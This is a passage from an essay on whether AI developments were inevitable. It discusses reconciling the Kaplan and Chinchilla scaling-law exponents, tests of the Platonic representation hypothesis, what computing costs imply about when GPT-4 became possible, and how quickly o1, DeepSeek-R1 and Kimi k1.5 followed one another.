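A second team, Pearce and Song (2024), gave a simpler explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. When Kaplan's team counted a model's weights, it left out the *embedding* weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These make up a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a big one. When Pearce and Song applied Hoffmann's formula to model sizes like Kaplan's and left out the same weights, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

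In both explanations, an incomplete count distorted the results for small models. They differ on how much the training settings contributed, partly because one team set out to explain 0.88 and the other 0.73. Neither team found that lowering the learning rate was the main cause. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's use of early, unfinished training.

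Teams that counted the same things and tuned their models carefully thus got nearly the same exponent, as expected if they were measuring a real regularity. The best formula is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas. On one large set of training runs, its formula extrapolated to other model sizes with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's. How well a formula predicts also depends on which runs it is fitted to. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that kept tokens and weights in proportion, then used them to predict runs that did not. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Hoffmann's formula averaged 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50.

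### Whether the laws describe the data or the design

In the formula, E depends partly on the text, since some text is harder to predict. It also depends on how the designer divides text into tokens, because a whole word is usually harder to guess than its last few letters.

The second term depends on the design by definition, since Hoffmann and colleagues describe it as the shortfall of a perfectly trained *transformer* with N weights. Porian and colleagues point out that the loss for a given N and D should ideally be the lowest that any architecture and training method could reach. That limit would be a natural regularity that every builder would face. But nobody can try every architecture, so researchers measure one configuration that earlier work found to be good.

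The slopes seem to depend on both the task and the architecture. Hestness's results suggest that the task matters most. However, the LSTM, the recurrent network that the transformer replaced, fell further behind the transformer as computation grew, so its slope must have been different. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Hestness's team varied the amount of data and the later comparison varied computation. Still, we can't assume that a law fitted to transformers would hold for whatever other inventors might have built.

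More data and computation seem to reduce error in a very wide range of AI systems, with diminishing returns. Any builder would probably have found this. The pattern only loosely constrains the form of a system, because a builder has to choose an architecture before anyone can measure how its error falls as data and computation grow.

A model's purpose also affects its form. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, 20 tokens per weight is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text, because smaller models cost less to run. They accept the same law but build a different model, much as mine owners with cheap coal kept buying Newcomen engines.

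The laws imply even less about order. Among models of one kind, weaker ones will usually come before stronger ones because they cost less. But the formula predicts average loss, not whether a model will learn to translate before it learns to write software.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A second possible regularity concerns what networks learn. A network turns each input into a list of numbers called a *representation*. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that different networks are converging on the same representation of the world. They named the idea after Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows that a deeper reality casts on a cave wall, and they treat pictures and text as the shadows.

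Two networks can have lists of different lengths, so researchers can't compare the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. The procedure can be followed with 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions:

1. A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption.
2. For a picture of a lighthouse, say, find the ten pictures with the most similar lists.
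3. For the lighthouse's caption, find the ten captions with the most similar lists.
4. Count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten pictures. If three do, the score is 0.3.
5. Average the scores over all 1,024 pairs.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks, even when the language models had trained only on text. The highest agreement scores were about 0.16, while two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

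"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. The paper also proves a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose two events each happen in 10 per cent of scenes and happen together in 5 per cent. If they were independent, they would happen together in only 1 per cent, so they occur together five times as often as chance predicts. Certain networks learn to represent the similarity of each pair of events as the logarithm of this ratio. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the ratios are the same for pictures and captions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions learn the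 same similarities.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture easily conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also leave open whether a score of 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences still unexplained. And they accept that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may have made networks more alike.

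Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't show that designers must choose the same architecture. The 78 vision networks had different architectures and training methods, so close agreement among them would mean that different designs can learn much the same thing.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. Larger networks tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and on many measures longer lists produce more accidental similarity. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With more pairs to choose from, the best match is higher.

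To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer had the right ones, and calculated the score again many times. They then found a threshold that shuffled data would rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

If the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.25, for example, the corrected score is only about 0.07. Scores below the threshold become zero.

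Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure that compares the whole arrangement of points, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

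But a neighbour in a collection of 1,024 pictures may not be very similar. If the collection has only two cars, they will be neighbours in both networks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore repeated the test with far more pictures and captions in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). For one vision network and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept most of their agreement, so the larger collection hadn't simply made agreement impossible.

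A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give in such a large collection, so the networks do share something, but apparently only at the level of broad categories. In Koepke and colleagues' example, the vision network matches a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches it with captions about the same model of car. Agreement stayed steady when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection, which also suggests a coarse match. They also found that newer, stronger language models no longer agreed more with vision networks.

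This also weakens the Aristotelian version. Gröger and colleagues' correction removes accidental similarity, but because they used the original 1,024 pairs, it can't show whether the remaining neighbours are close.

Some of the similarity may come from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on a similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated in wide networks, so part of the 0.864 could be spurious. But if the result holds up, some of what looks like convergence on reality comes from developers copying the transformer design.

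Critics also dispute what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't settle what a representation is about. For example, if part of a network responds to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, it could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "horse or dark cow" and always be right. Even a perfect similarity score between two networks wouldn't show which. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share structure but denies that they are approaching a representation of ultimate reality.

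The training method can also determine which similarities appear. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves this for a very simple kind of network, in which the procedure that sets the weights determines whether distances match across separate runs.

These results have the same weakness as evidence for inevitability as Bell's and Gray's telephones, because the networks did not have independent starting points. Most of the language models learned from similar web text, written by people with similar eyes and interests. Any builder who used such material would plausibly get a network that groups cars with cars, but the finer arrangement seems to depend on the medium and the training. None of this gives a date by which anyone would have built such a network.

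### What computing power implies about dates

Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Barnett and colleagues present the two-year gap as a sign that inventions follow quickly once the means exist.

Scaling laws give this argument some support. If loss depends mainly on the amount of computation and text, then a team with enough of both and a reasonable architecture can reach a given loss without a rare insight. One company dropping out would matter less, because another could buy the same chips. Google and Anthropic both released models roughly as capable as GPT-4 within about a year of its release in March 2023, although they already knew it could be done.

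A scaling law predicts how much computation an improvement takes, but the date of the improvement depends on when somebody pays for that computation. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, halving the part of the loss that exceeds E takes about 49 times as much computation. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years. A developer with a constant budget would wait about 11 years to afford this improvement, while one who raises the budget tenfold would wait less than five. Investors' decision to fund the larger budget would move the date by more than six years, with no change in physics or in anyone's knowledge.

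Nvidia's revenue doesn't reflect such decisions, because it shows roughly how many chips the whole world had bought, including those in gaming computers and in the data centres of thousands of firms. A laboratory still had to get enough of them into one place. OpenAI could attempt this partly because Microsoft had agreed in 2019 to invest a billion dollars in it, when few companies were willing to spend heavily on language models. The two years between chips and model depended on what people expected to gain, as did the lag that Schmookler asked about.

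The estimate also combines the chips of 2020 with the methods of 2022. Until Hoffmann's paper appeared in March 2022, developers who followed Kaplan's rule could waste about half their computation, as happened with Gopher. To match GPT-4, a team in 2020 would probably have needed more computation than OpenAI used. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or how much computation went into training it, so outsiders can't tell how much the newer methods helped. Allowing for those methods would put the date when GPT-4 became possible after 2020 and shorten the gap. This would support the claim that invention is prompt, but the date would then depend on when researchers learned the methods as well as on when chips became cheap.

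GPT-4 is also a single case, and the essay could use it only because somebody had built it. A fair test would list everything the chips of 2020 made possible and count what arrived late or hasn't arrived.

### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

Reasoning models are a second case. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 both came out 130 days after o1.

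Both Chinese companies used trial and error, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a sum with a known answer, and a program checks the results. If one attempt in four is right, it scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25. The right attempt is 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempt and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. Neither company used a separate network to judge half-finished answers.

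Moonshot's and DeepSeek's training methods share an operating principle but differ in form. Moonshot first showed its model worked examples of long reasoning, while DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without any. Moonshot also penalised needlessly long answers, and its model, Kimi k1.5, could reason about pictures. OpenAI hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't say how closely it matches either.

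The short interval after o1 is weak evidence of independent invention. OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement learning (the general name for this kind of trial and error) and that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It also published samples of the model's reasoning. Its rivals therefore knew the goal, the general method and, most usefully, that the method worked.

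DeepSeek had developed part of R1's method independently. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published the technique of comparing each attempt with the group's average and used it to improve a model's mathematics. This makes it likely that DeepSeek would eventually have built something like R1 without OpenAI, but it doesn't show when.

Suppose a rival doesn't know whether long reasoning will help, and its success rate is 0.5 per year. After seeing o1, it works harder and its rate rises to 3 per year, so its average wait falls from two years to four months. From the 130 days we can learn something about the second rate but almost nothing about the first, and we need the first to judge how much OpenAI's work mattered. Internal notes from before September 2024, comparable to Cocks's at GCHQ, would be better evidence. The shared release date adds little, because companies choose when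 to announce a model.

Computing power explains the timing of reasoning models less well than it explains the timing of GPT-4. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning stage cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments. Even so, a company that could afford to train a GPT-4-level model in 2022 could have afforded the extra stage, but o1 didn't appear until two years later. Some of that time probably went into finding a method that worked and some into improving the underlying models. Two years makes little difference to whether reasoning models would exist by 2030, but it is a long time for a company that claims it can hasten progress or a government that wants time to prepare.

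Developers had less choice about the order of the two stages. Trial and error works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 47 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but the chance falls to 0.6 per cent if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. A fairly capable language model therefore had to come before a reasoning model of this kind. Mathematics and programming were natural subjects to start with, because a program can check the answers easily.
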